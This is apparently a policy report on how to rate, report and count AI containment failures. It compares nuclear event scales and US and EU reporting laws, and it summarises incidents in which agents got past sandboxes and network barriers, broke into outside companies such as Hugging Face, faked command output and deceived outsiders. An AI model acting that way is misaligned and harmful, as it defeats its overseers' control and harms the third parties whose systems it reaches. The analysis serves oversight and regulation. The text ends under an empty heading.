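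OpenAI's 2026 documents treat the hazard and the event separately. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for four areas, including loss of control, and a separate procedure for detecting and triaging critical safety incidents. In September the company added *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers the cases it will report, the disclosure process and the contents of each report, and published six reports at the same time.

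Anthropic explained the severity of its hacking incidents in prose, giving three mitigating facts: the models never stopped working on the exercise they had been given, each incident involved a single instance of Claude, and Claude never tried to conceal evidence. These facts are worth recording, but they describe the model's conduct, and a database of several hundred rows is just as exposed whether one agent opened it or several did.

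### The nuclear event scale

Nuclear regulators have had a scale for rating events, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), since 1990. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *INES User's Manual* (2009) explains how to use it. Events without safety significance are Level 0, incidents are Levels 1 to 3, and accidents are Levels 4 to 7. The designers intended each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl is rated Level 7, Three Mile Island Level 5, and an event with a single death from radiation Level 4.

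A rater assesses an event's effect on three areas: people and the environment, radiological barriers inside a major facility, and defence in depth. The highest of the three results becomes the rating. Defence in depth is the practice of having several safety measures, so that one can fail without causing an accident. It is rated separately because most events are failures of equipment or procedure that hurt nobody. If only actual consequences counted, these events would all be rated Level 0, whether they were trivial faults or narrow escapes.

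An event that has only made an accident more likely can't be rated above Level 3. Below that cap, the rating at many facilities depends on the worst accident possible there and on how many independent safety layers remain.

| Safety layers left | Worst accident would be Level 5–7 | Worst accident would be Level 3–4 | Worst accident would be Level 1–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than three | 0 | 0 | 0 |
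| Three | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| One or none | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The rater may add one level, within the cap, if several failures share a cause, if procedures are inadequate, or if the safety culture is poor. A layer should fail only about once in every hundred times the facility needs it. Two devices that depend on the same support system count as one layer, and surveillance counts only if someone can act on what it finds.

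In one of the manual's examples, ice obstructed the cooling water intake at a power station, and a reactor ran for about an hour without any of its on-site electricity supplies. Nothing happened to the reactor in that hour. The station lost its connection to the grid shortly afterwards, by which time two of the four on-site generators were working again. The manual rates the event at Level 3 under similar rules for operating reactors.

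The rule about shared support fits AI test environments well. One flaw in the package service was enough to get past both OpenAI's sandbox and its network boundary, so a nuclear rater would probably have counted them as one layer rather than two for internet access.

Other parts of the scale fit less well. The IAEA excludes security-related events and malicious acts, which would rule out the theft of weights and perhaps an agent's break-in. The agency also warns against using ratings to compare the safety of facilities or countries, because they report minor events differently.

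### Scales for loss of control

Writers on AI have proposed several scales for rating how severe it is when humans can no longer direct or stop a system. Gruetzemacher rates an incident by the response it merits.

- Class 0 needs only local measures, up to disrupting one data centre.
- Class 1 justifies substantial restrictions on critical infrastructure, such as shutting down cloud regions or parts of a network.
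- Class 2 justifies a widespread emergency shutdown, possibly including electricity, despite catastrophic side effects.

The paper also separates adversarial incidents, in which a system deliberately undermines human control, from accidental ones, in which humans lose control through speed, complexity or dependence. It places adversarial incidents on a grid according to the system's strategic capability and how entrenched it is in infrastructure. A capable system that has just become independent but has no backup copies is dangerous but still vulnerable, so even a few hours' delay in responding matters. A swarm of agents spread over many devices is hard to remove, even though each agent is weak. For accidental incidents, the grid replaces capability with the speed of events and how tightly the systems depend on each other.

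The nuclear manual forbids rating an event by the size of the emergency response, because officials may take precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. Gruetzemacher's classes partly avoid this problem because they depend on the response an incident warrants rather than the one it gets. During a crisis, though, people will find it hard to distinguish the two.

Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of loss of control by severity and persistence. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. They plotted 12 scenarios from the literature on these two axes, using economic impact as a stand-in, and set the upper limit for a deviation at the threshold that US agencies use for national-level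 events. They don't consider any of the boundaries exact.

Both scales are too coarse for the incidents of 2026. The police tip and the Hugging Face intrusion would both be deviations, and neither would rate above Class 0. They might not qualify for a class, because Gruetzemacher's definition requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

A third scale measures how much warning has accumulated. In IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Level 0 is normal operation and Level 1 covers warning signs seen only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in production, or several research findings that point to the same sign. IST puts the Hugging Face, Anthropic and UK AI Security Institute cases at Level 2. That rating depends on what counts as "production". The agents were running in tests, but IST gives more weight to the fact that their actions reached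 systems in everyday use.

Governments can't tell from any of this when to act. In July 2025 Somani and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation in companies' safety frameworks. They recommend that developers define escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly. Gruetzemacher, whose classes were published in May 2026, does at least put responses in order, but acknowledges that the boundaries between classes are unclear.

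### Four cases scored

A scale for containment failures has to distinguish between events that all rate near the bottom of those scales. The example below uses five of the seven axes. It leaves out persistence, which overlaps with reversibility, and capability, which describes the model rather than the failure.

| Axis | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Nothing outside the approved scope | One system or person | Several systems in one organisation | Several organisations |
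| Third-party harm | None known | Nuisance or small cost | Serious loss, such as confidential data | Injury, or serious loss at many organisations |
| Irreversibility | Nothing to undo | Can be undone completely | Can be undone in part | Can't be undone, or nobody can show that it has been |
| Barriers left | Three or more | Two | One | None |
| First to notice | The operator, within a day | The operator, within a week | The operator, later | Someone else |

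Two of the four cases are real and two are invented. In the first invented case, an employee copies a current model's weights to a work laptop. An automatic alert goes off and the company recovers the laptop the same day, but it can't rule out a further copy from the logs. In the second, an agent tries a hundred times to reach the internet, and the last working barrier stops every attempt. A monitor then ends the run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a real control of this type, a classifier that blocks such an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

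The scores are illustrative, and another rater could defend different ones.

| Case | Reach | Harm | Irreversibility | Barriers left | First to notice | Highest | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| False police tip | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Recovered copy of weights | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Blocked attempts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

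The order of the middle two cases depends on how the scores are combined. Ranking by the highest score puts the copied weights level with the Hugging Face intrusion and above the police tip. Adding the scores puts the tip above the weights, because several small problems together score higher than one that may be permanent, though most people would probably worry more about the weights.

Adding scores also assumes that a point on one axis equals a point on another. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* rates harm in ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy, and explicitly makes no claim that levels in different categories are equivalent. The total also depends on what counts as a barrier. If someone counted a detective's own checks as a second barrier, the tip's total would fall to 6, tying with the weights.

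The highest-score rule has the opposite weakness. It gives the blocked attempts the same rating as the false tip, although only the tip reached anyone. A single piece of evidence can also change the overall rating. If the laptop's logs later proved that no other copy existed, the irreversibility score would fall to 1 and the overall rating from 3 to 2. The rule works only if a 3 is roughly equally severe on every axis. The IAEA tries to ensure this with detailed criteria and a final check against the general description of each level.

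For a public label, the highest score is the better of the two rules, because it still shows a single grave problem when the rest of the record is clean. The full row of scores should appear beside it. Neither rule reflects how often the agent tried, so the number of attempts should have its own entry.

### Actual harm or revealed danger

The scores for the blocked attempts raise a more basic disagreement about whether to rate an event by the harm it caused or by what it revealed. The attempts harmed nobody, so they would score zero for harm, but they revealed that an agent had come within one barrier of the internet.

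Rating failures by harm lets investigators check the rating by counting the affected machines and asking their owners what they lost. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) labels that event an incident and not merely a hazard because it compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. The entry is part of a monitor whose contents are not the organisation's official view. Rating by harm also avoids penalising operators for logging what their barriers stop.

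The harm a failure causes depends partly on luck and on the victim. IST points out that Hugging Face uses AI in its own defences, which may have made detection easier, and that a similar intrusion elsewhere could have caused more damage. The agents' conduct would have been the same. IST considers the UK institute's case the most concerning of the three it examined because an agent combined deception with technical skill, even though the institute found no resulting harm.

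The nuclear scale addresses a similar problem by including the quantity of radioactive material released in its criteria for Levels 4 to 7. Prompt evacuation can keep radiation doses low after a major accident, so a rating based on doses alone would make the accident look minor.

The main objection to rating potential harm is that it is guesswork. A nuclear rater can work out the maximum possible harm from the inventory of radioactive material on site, and a small research reactor doesn't contain enough to exceed Level 4. An agent has no such inventory, and the harm it could do depends on the model's abilities and what it can reach. A critic could therefore argue that any event with an advanced model might have ended in catastrophe, which would give every such event the top rating. A developer rating its own event has a reason to rate it too low. Even for nuclear events, where the inventory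 is known and raters have decades of experience to draw on, counting safety layers "inevitably requires some judgement", according to the nuclear manual.

A two-part rating separates measured harm from estimated harm. The first number gives the harm so far. The second gives the harm that would probably have followed if one more barrier had failed. Limiting the estimate to one more barrier is a proposal, but it resembles the IAEA's practice of reserving its top defence-in-depth rating for events in which one further failure would have led to an accident. Both numbers below use the harm scale from the scoring example and, like that example, are illustrative.

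| Case | Harm so far | If one more barrier had failed | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Confidential data and credentials taken | The agents' altered code reaches production and affects many users | 2 / 3 |
| False police tip | A nuisance | Detectives act on a false statement about a murder | 1 / 2 |
| Recovered copy of weights | None known | A stranger can run the model without its safeguards | 0 / 3 |
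| Blocked attempts | None | The agent gets online and breaks into a company | 0 / 2 |

The second number is still an estimate, and it depends on where the model falls on the capability axis. The 3 for the weights assumes a model that could help someone do serious damage, and for a weak model it might be 1. A rater who can't choose between two values should publish the range, the reasons for it, and the barrier they imagined failing, so that a reader who disagrees can see which assumption to change.

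The operator usually has the logs and has to supply the first number. An outside evaluator with access to the same logs should set the second, since the operator has an interest in keeping it low. Both can do this before the investigation is complete. The nuclear manual recommends a provisional rating while details are missing, then a final one that explains any difference from the first rating. On the day the company recovered the laptop, the entry could have read "0 / 1–3, provisional".

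## Checking whether the law requires a report

A high severity rating doesn't mean the law requires a report. In the invented case of the laptop, a stranger might have obtained a working copy of a current model, yet none of the three US state laws on frontier AI would require the company to tell the state. Those laws and the EU's AI Act each have their own definition of a reportable event, based mostly on harm to people and property, so an event has to be checked against each law separately.

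Laws that require these reports are recent. Only China and the EU had reporting mandates for general-purpose AI in July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow on 1 January 2027. No US federal law clearly requires developers to report breakouts, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis. Ordinary data breach laws may still apply when an AI agent causes a breach.

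### The definition that three states share

The state laws apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must report "critical safety incidents". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, Institute for Law and AI) explains that all three laws define this term identically. The definition has four categories.

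| Category | Harm required | An event that falls outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration | Death or bodily injury | A thief copies a complete model, and nobody is hurt |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | An agent's cyberattack causes $900 million in damage |
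| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | An agent runs for a month on a stranger's servers |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the event must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" | An agent deceives a stranger |

One injured person is enough for the weights and loss-of-control categories. The bar for catastrophic risk is far higher, and the harm must also come about in particular ways. METR's comparison of the laws lists these ways as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and a model autonomously carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, damage excludes lost equity value, so a fall in a victim's share price wouldn't count toward the billion-dollar threshold.

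Only the deception category can apply when nobody has suffered harm, and it covers only deception aimed at the developer. In the UK AI Security Institute's case, the agent's false identities deceived outsiders, so the category doesn't apply unless the agent also misled Anthropic, which had developed the model.

The definition also leaves out models trained with less computing power. California encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents involving such models, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. The threshold measures computation rather than ability, so an efficiently trained model could be dangerous and still fall below it. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object to this focus on the largest developers, citing the experimental worm described earlier, which ran on models anyone can download. Someone who released such a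 worm would have no duty to report it under these laws, and the model's developer might never hear of it.

### Deadlines and what a report contains

In California, the developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. New York's reports go to its Department of Financial Services, and Illinois's go to its emergency management agency and attorney general. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

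California's report has to contain only four things:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies
- a short and plain description
- whether it involved internal use of a model.

A developer could comply without explaining which barrier failed, how many outside systems the agent reached or whether anything is still running. Biosafety's Form 3 includes questions about most of these points. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but the statute doesn't require it to.

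Members of the public can use the same reporting mechanism, so a maintainer who receives malicious code from an agent could notify California directly. The Office must review developers' reports and may review the public's. Developers' reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office must send the legislature and governor an annual summary of anonymised, combined incident data. If the definition doesn't change, the first summary may contain very little.

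A large developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) has two other duties that may bring an incident to California's attention. It must send the state summaries, normally every three months, of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. It must also follow its published safety framework, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for each violation. Someone checking an event should read the company's framework as well as the statute, because the company may have promised more than the incident definition requires.

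### The Hugging Face intrusion under state law

Nobody died or suffered bodily injury in the intrusion, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. That rules out every category except deception, which has three conditions. The table follows Arnold and Llerena's analysis, with shortened verdicts.

| Condition | For | Against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen information | They may have used every available means without trying to hide it | Arguable |
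| This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | The test was meant to measure hacking in a controlled environment, and OpenAI had not planned an attack on a real company | It was still an evaluation of hacking | Arguably met |
| The manner demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents attacked a real company on their own | Financial harm was limited, nobody was injured, and most improvements in AI raise the possible consequences | Hardest to satisfy |

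Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before OpenAI and METR published their detailed accounts. The later evidence strengthens the argument for deception, since some agents faked the output of commands. But OpenAI saw no tampering that affected its monitors' logs, and the agents got past the network controls by exploiting a flaw. The law requires the deception to serve the purpose of subverting controls or monitoring, and it isn't clear that faking the output of a small test served that purpose.

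The condition about catastrophic risk remains the main obstacle. Someone who believes that the models had reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold would probably consider it met, but someone judging by the damage would not. California officials said that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta concluded that no breakout had yet clearly met the shared definition.

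OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents on 20 July. If the incident had qualified, the company would have had to report it by 4 August under California's deadline, or by 23 July under a 72-hour rule. The report would have needed to cover only California's four items. OpenAI's voluntary accounts went well beyond those, and the law would not have required the company to describe the earlier failures in May and June.

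Arnold and Llerena also object that the law makes reporting depend on information the report is meant to produce. A developer often can't know whether an agent deceived it, or whether the event points to greater risk, until it has investigated. The select agent rule avoids this problem because a needlestick alone is enough to require a report.

### The EU's definition and its additions

The AI Act's reporting duty covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which is a tenth of the US states' threshold. The EU's AI Office can exempt a model above 10²⁵ operations or include one below it. Article 55 requires developers of these models to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

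The Act's definition of a serious incident refers to AI systems, the products built around models, rather than to models themselves. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes it as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
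- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition is broader than the state one, since one serious loss of property could be enough. It still doesn't cover an intrusion by itself. Fischer and Presta think it arguably excludes the Hugging Face case, because none of the listed harms followed. An intrusion that exposed the personal data of people in the EU might qualify more easily, since data protection is a fundamental right there.

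Two further documents widen the definition. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for its signatories to report several types of incident.

| First report due under the Code | What happened |
|---|---|
| Within 2 days | Critical infrastructure suffered a serious disruption |
| Within 5 days | A serious cybersecurity breach took place, which includes exfiltration of weights |
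| Within 10 days | Someone died |
| Within 15 days | Property, the environment, people's health or their fundamental rights suffered serious harm |

The entry for cybersecurity breaches matters most for containment failures, because it covers stolen weights even if nobody has used them. It probably also covers a model that copied itself out, since the Code's security rules count self-exfiltration as an insider threat. A signatory must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must cover the root cause, the chain of events and the corrective measures, so they are far more useful than the short statement California requires.

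Meta hasn't signed the Code, so it must show by other means that it meets the same duty under the Act. The Code's five-day deadline therefore doesn't bind Meta directly, and the Act's "without undue delay" is more open to interpretation.

For the Hugging Face case, the Code gives a clearer answer than the Act. Agents broke into both OpenAI's own package service and Hugging Face's production machines, so there was a serious breach whether the term covers the developer's systems or the victim's. Counting from 20 July, a first report would have been due on 25 July. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Whether it was required to do so depends on whether the Act applied to the models.

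### Models that nobody has released

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. If that exclusion covers the internal research model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, the reporting duty may not cover most of the attack. The remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had already placed that model on the EU market, the Act could still apply to the model's part in the attack.

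*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these tests. Neither reading of the exemption is satisfactory. A broad exemption would exclude the period when developers run their strongest models with the fewest safeguards. A narrow one could subject every experiment to regulation, although the drafters evidently meant to leave room for research.

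The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after judging the documents they had voluntarily disclosed insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Euronews report. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that as of 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies and had opened no formal proceedings, although some commentators already call this an investigation. Proceedings could begin in December or slip to January.

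People familiar with the plans say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which is a separate charge from failing to report. A developer could break the Act by running a dangerous test without proper precautions, even if it notified the AI Office on time, or by failing to report even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

The EU's approach may also work poorly for groups of agents. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents*, published by Tech Policy Press, criticises the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents for concentrating on a single agent that fails once. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents shared methods and credentials over several weeks. A developer that assessed each run separately might find none of them serious and miss what the agents had done together.

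### The four kinds of failure against each law

The table below assumes that the law covers the developer and the model, that nobody was injured, and that any damage was well below $1 billion. Its readings of the law are proposals, since regulators have ruled on hardly any of these cases.

| Kind of failure | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act's own definition | EU Code of Practice | Counterpart under the select agent rule |
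|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox circumvention | Arguable if the agent deceived its developer, otherwise not reportable | Not reportable without a listed harm | Arguable, depending on how serious the breach was | Reportable as a release |
| Outside resource use | Usually not reportable, because any deception is normally aimed at outsiders | Arguable if it seriously harms property or infringes protected rights | Arguable, and strongest for a break-in | Reportable as a release if it exposes a worker |
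| Weight exfiltration | Not reportable if a person took them, arguable if the model deceived its developer to do so | Arguable, if stolen weights count as serious harm to property | Reportable within 5 days | Reportable as a theft or loss |
| Self-propagation | Arguable if the agent deceived its developer, otherwise not reportable | Not reportable without a listed harm | Arguable, and reportable if non-public weights left as well | Reportable already, as the release that caused the infection |

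The largest gap is in the weights row. A laboratory has to report a missing vial at once, but if a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's best model, the state laws would require no incident report until someone was hurt. By then the developer might be unable to connect the injury to the theft.

A developer that merely can't account for its weights has an even weaker duty to report. Neither the state definition nor the Code's list of incidents lists loss separately, so the developer must decide whether missing logs amount to a serious breach. Blocked attempts fall outside the state laws unless they meet the deception conditions, and the EU definition requires an actual outcome.

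The rules also differ on who must report. The select agent rule requires whoever discovers a theft or loss to report it, while the AI laws require the developer to report, even if an outside testing company or a government institute ran the agent and noticed the problem first. The state deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident, so a tester who delays telling the developer also delays the report.

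### Proposals to widen the duty

Arnold and Llerena propose requiring reports of the information most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. They suggest including unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in areas such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. They say model theft and loss of control should be reportable even without harm, and that deception should be enough to trigger a report but not necessary for one. They also want regulators to be able to adjust the list, since an event that is surprising this year may be routine later.

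"Unexpected" is a hard test to enforce, because a developer could say it had expected almost anything. "A safety or security failure" is easier to check against the settings and logs. That test would cover the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests, even if the models had done nothing with it.

GovAI goes further and recommends mandatory reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, rules on which data developers must preserve, and follow-up to ensure that developers fix what went wrong. The rule on data may matter most, because investigators can't determine whether a barrier failed or the agent found a gap once the logs are gone.

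California has begun to reconsider its definition. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it after the Hugging Face intrusion. On 18 September, the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked for recommendations on several changes, including a definition that covers "a range of loss-of-control incidents", particularly those recently reported.

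The resulting recommendations appeared two months later. They would expand incident reporting, require verified plans for shutting models down and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations don't change SB 53 by themselves. If the legislature acts on them, the wording will matter, because "loss of control" is as hard to define as deception. In the UK institute's case, someone could argue that the testers never lost control, since they could have stopped the agent at any time.

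Federal pressure to report incidents has come from the White House. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. A White House task force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It put a defence official in charge of designing a reporting process. However, no federal statute clearly imposes this duty, and the incident practices that federal agencies published the next day are voluntary.

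| Measure | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | Require reports within 72 hours, using California's definition | Enacted, in force from 1 January 2027 |
| California's recommendations | Expand incident reporting and add shutdown powers | Published on 18 November, not law |
| White House reporting process | Let developers flag breaches and other incidents to federal officials | Assigned to an official in October |
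| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Commit OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia to four layers of controls and audits | Signed in September, voluntary |
| EU investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic | Test whether the AI Act reaches internal research | In preparation, not opened |

### The case for a narrow trigger

A narrow definition has advantages. Reports take time to write during an emergency, when the same staff may be trying to cut off an agent. A regulator that receives too many may overlook the serious ones. A company that has to report whatever it finds may decide to look less carefully.

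The easiest objection to answer is that an initial report takes too much effort. Filling in California's four items takes little work compared with investigating an intrusion. Arnold and Llerena suggest keeping narrow triggers for the more burdensome disclosures and using wider ones where the report is short. If even a short report would interfere with the response, a simple notice could come first and the details later.

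They also think that many events, including ones like the Hugging Face intrusion, may allow longer deadlines. That is reasonable for an account of the causes, which took OpenAI weeks to establish, but less so for notifying the people affected, who may have stolen credentials to revoke. A law could require the developer to notify them promptly and allow it more time to send the regulator a full analysis.

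Over-reporting deserves more weight. In the ScopeBench experiment, even the model with the fewest violations broke a written rule in about 13 per cent of runs. At that rate, a review of 141,006 runs, the size of Anthropic's, would produce about 18,000 reports. Ordinary rates should be much lower, but even one violation in a thousand runs would produce 141 reports. Laboratories' experience also suggests that a low reporting threshold mostly produces reports of harmless events.

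Periodic summaries would reduce the burden. Developers could report blocked attempts and trivial effects as totals, and send individual reports only for events above a higher threshold. This would still capture the near misses that GovAI wants reported, without requiring an official to read thousands of nearly identical forms. Arnold and Llerena also favour periodic reporting, and would let companies anonymise and combine some reports.

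The risk of discouraging tests is harder to remove. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching its own records. If the law had penalised it for what it found, a competitor that never searched would have looked safer. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company can't avoid reporting by skipping the assessments. GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly from some of the legal consequences. A safe harbour could also protect a careless company, so a pilot is wiser than a permanent exemption.

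None of these objections justifies waiting for an injury. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 was supposed to give policymakers evidence about risks before they had to decide on stricter rules. A definition that leaves out the year's best-documented incidents provides little of that evidence.

A trigger modelled on the select agent rule would depend on what crossed a boundary. Under the proposed trigger, a developer would have to file a separate report if an agent broke into a system without the owner's consent, if weights left their authorised environment or the developer could not account for them, or if an unauthorised copy of an agent was running. Smaller effects, such as the visa applications and the false police tip, would go into the periodic summary if the developer had told those affected. The Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's break-ins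 would each need a separate report. The UK institute's case would not, unless the trigger also covered serious attempts that an outsider had to stop. It probably should cover them, because the maintainer who refused the code was the last barrier in that case.

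## Counting incidents, near misses and delays

Published incident totals depend on how an incident is defined, just as the number of reports a regulator receives depends on the reporting trigger it chooses. Bouke's audit is a good example because it lists 22 incidents in one table with the same columns for each. The audit included an event only if a language-model agent had produced or attempted an effect outside the scope its operator had approved. The event also needed a first-hand source, such as a developer's own report, dated between 1 January 2025 and 26 September 2026.

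### One list, several totals

| Rule for counting | Incidents | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt or effect outside the sanctioned scope | 22 | Nothing |
| Effect outside the sanctioned scope | 20 | Two experiments whose effects stayed in a sandbox by design |
| Open outbound access helped cause it | 19 | The same two, and an agent that deleted a production database |
| Took place in an evaluation | 12 | Training runs, internal tests and ordinary use |
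| Several agents took part | 7 | All of Anthropic's break-ins, among others |
| The agent could not finish the task within scope | 6 | Cases where it could, and nine where the reports leave it open |
| Took place in ordinary use | 1 | Everything except the database deletion |

Someone designing a test environment would want the count of 12, and someone studying how agents cooperate would want the count of 7. The count could be zero under the three state laws.

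The list includes only one case from ordinary use, probably more because of how incidents get reported than because of how products behave. A developer that investigates a failed test often publishes a report, whereas a user whose agent misbehaves usually doesn't. For example, ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals and cyber security agency, relied on a news report for the facts of the gym booking, which it used to warn that agents may exploit loopholes. That case isn't among the 22, and neither is ROME, the agent that mined cryptocurrency, although its developers described the episode themselves. The false police tip became public in October, after the cut-off. Bouke therefore treats the totals as counts within the list rather than worldwide estimates.

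Some of the totals are also more reliable than others. A second coder, working blind, re-answered three of the audit's questions for every incident. The two coders agreed in 86 per cent of cases on whether several agents took part, but in only 55 per cent on whether the task was feasible. Feasibility can be hard to judge. Bouke codes the task in the AISI case as infeasible, but AISI wrote that a misconfigured prompt had led the agent to believe, incorrectly, that no solution existed within scope. The second coder didn't recheck effects or open access, so the totals of 20 and 19 rest on one coder's reading.

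### Sorting the 22 into four kinds

Bouke's table supports only part of a count by the four kinds used here.

| Kind of failure | What the table supports | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox circumvention | At least 6, all with a reported misconfiguration | Whether open access was a mistake or deliberate |
| Outside resource use | About 15 | Who owned the systems in several other cases |
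| Weight exfiltration | None recorded | Any column on weights |
| Self-propagation | None recorded | Whether an agent started any of the others |

The developers' own accounts raise the first number to nine by adding the Hugging Face intrusion, the notes that OpenAI's agents exchanged in May and, less certainly, the Gemini case.

For outside resource use, 15 incidents are coded for a credential, a public hosting service or a fictional target that collided with a real one. The count must exclude the May notes, because OpenAI had given its agents the credential they used. It must also include the early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which has none of those codes but, according to Anthropic, broke into third parties' systems. These two changes leave the total at 15.

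The two zeros are much weaker evidence because Bouke didn't ask about copied weights or unauthorised copies of agents. Either could have happened without being recorded.

### What counts as one incident

The audit counts Gemini's intrusions at three companies as one incident but Anthropic's four break-ins as four. The choice of unit matters even more for the largest case.

| Unit | Hugging Face intrusion | AISI case | Anthropic's break-ins |
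|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the audit | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Agents or runs that took part | About 700 | 10 | 7 |
| Actions | Roughly 17,600 | 19 | Not published |

Even the counts within the bottom row aren't comparable with each other. Hugging Face counted individual steps, while AISI grouped many steps into each of its 19 actions and stressed that the actions weren't separate incidents. Loose descriptions add to the confusion. Axios wrote of "thousands" of agents on the message board, but METR counted about 1,200.

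Counting incidents also requires deciding when each one starts and ends. METR's count covers 7 to 13 July, a period that OpenAI defined. On 19 July, after that period ended, agents running on a different internal model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI separates the attacks on its own infrastructure from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face.

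This report proposes counting two effects as one incident if the first supplied something that the second used, such as a credential, a flaw or a message. The events of 19 July would then belong to the larger incident, and Anthropic's four break-ins would stay separate. The rule depends on evidence of a link, so totals may fall as investigators learn more. The record should therefore also give the number of runs, agents and affected organisations.

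### Two ratios that don't compare

Anthropic's July review found 3 incidents, which affected six of 141,006 runs, and AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The shares of runs affected are about 0.004 per cent and 8.2 per cent, so AISI's rate is about 1,900 times as high. Using Anthropic's incident count instead gives about 0.002 per cent and widens the gap to roughly 3,900 times, but that compares incidents with affected runs.

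Even that smaller gap is not a meaningful comparison. AISI repeated one challenge with the internet open in every run, while Anthropic's total combined many evaluations in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The mix of models also differed. AISI published its total because something had gone wrong in those runs, and nobody publishes a similar figure for each challenge that ends without incident.

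An incident rate can change with its denominator even if the agents stay the same. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. The rate went from one in 47,000 in July to one in 120 million, an apparent 2,600-fold improvement, although Anthropic had found one more incident. In most of the added transcripts, the agent probably never had a comparable opportunity.

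A usable rate would cover only runs in which the failure could have happened, with the same model, a similar task, the same network access and the same method of searching. Four runs attacked the company whose name matched a fictional target, but Anthropic's July report doesn't give the total number of runs of that challenge. The rate would be 80 per cent if there were five runs and below 1 per cent if there were 500. *Benchmark Contamination* rejects any inference about frequency from the Hugging Face intrusion because it is one disclosed event.

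### From first signal to disclosure

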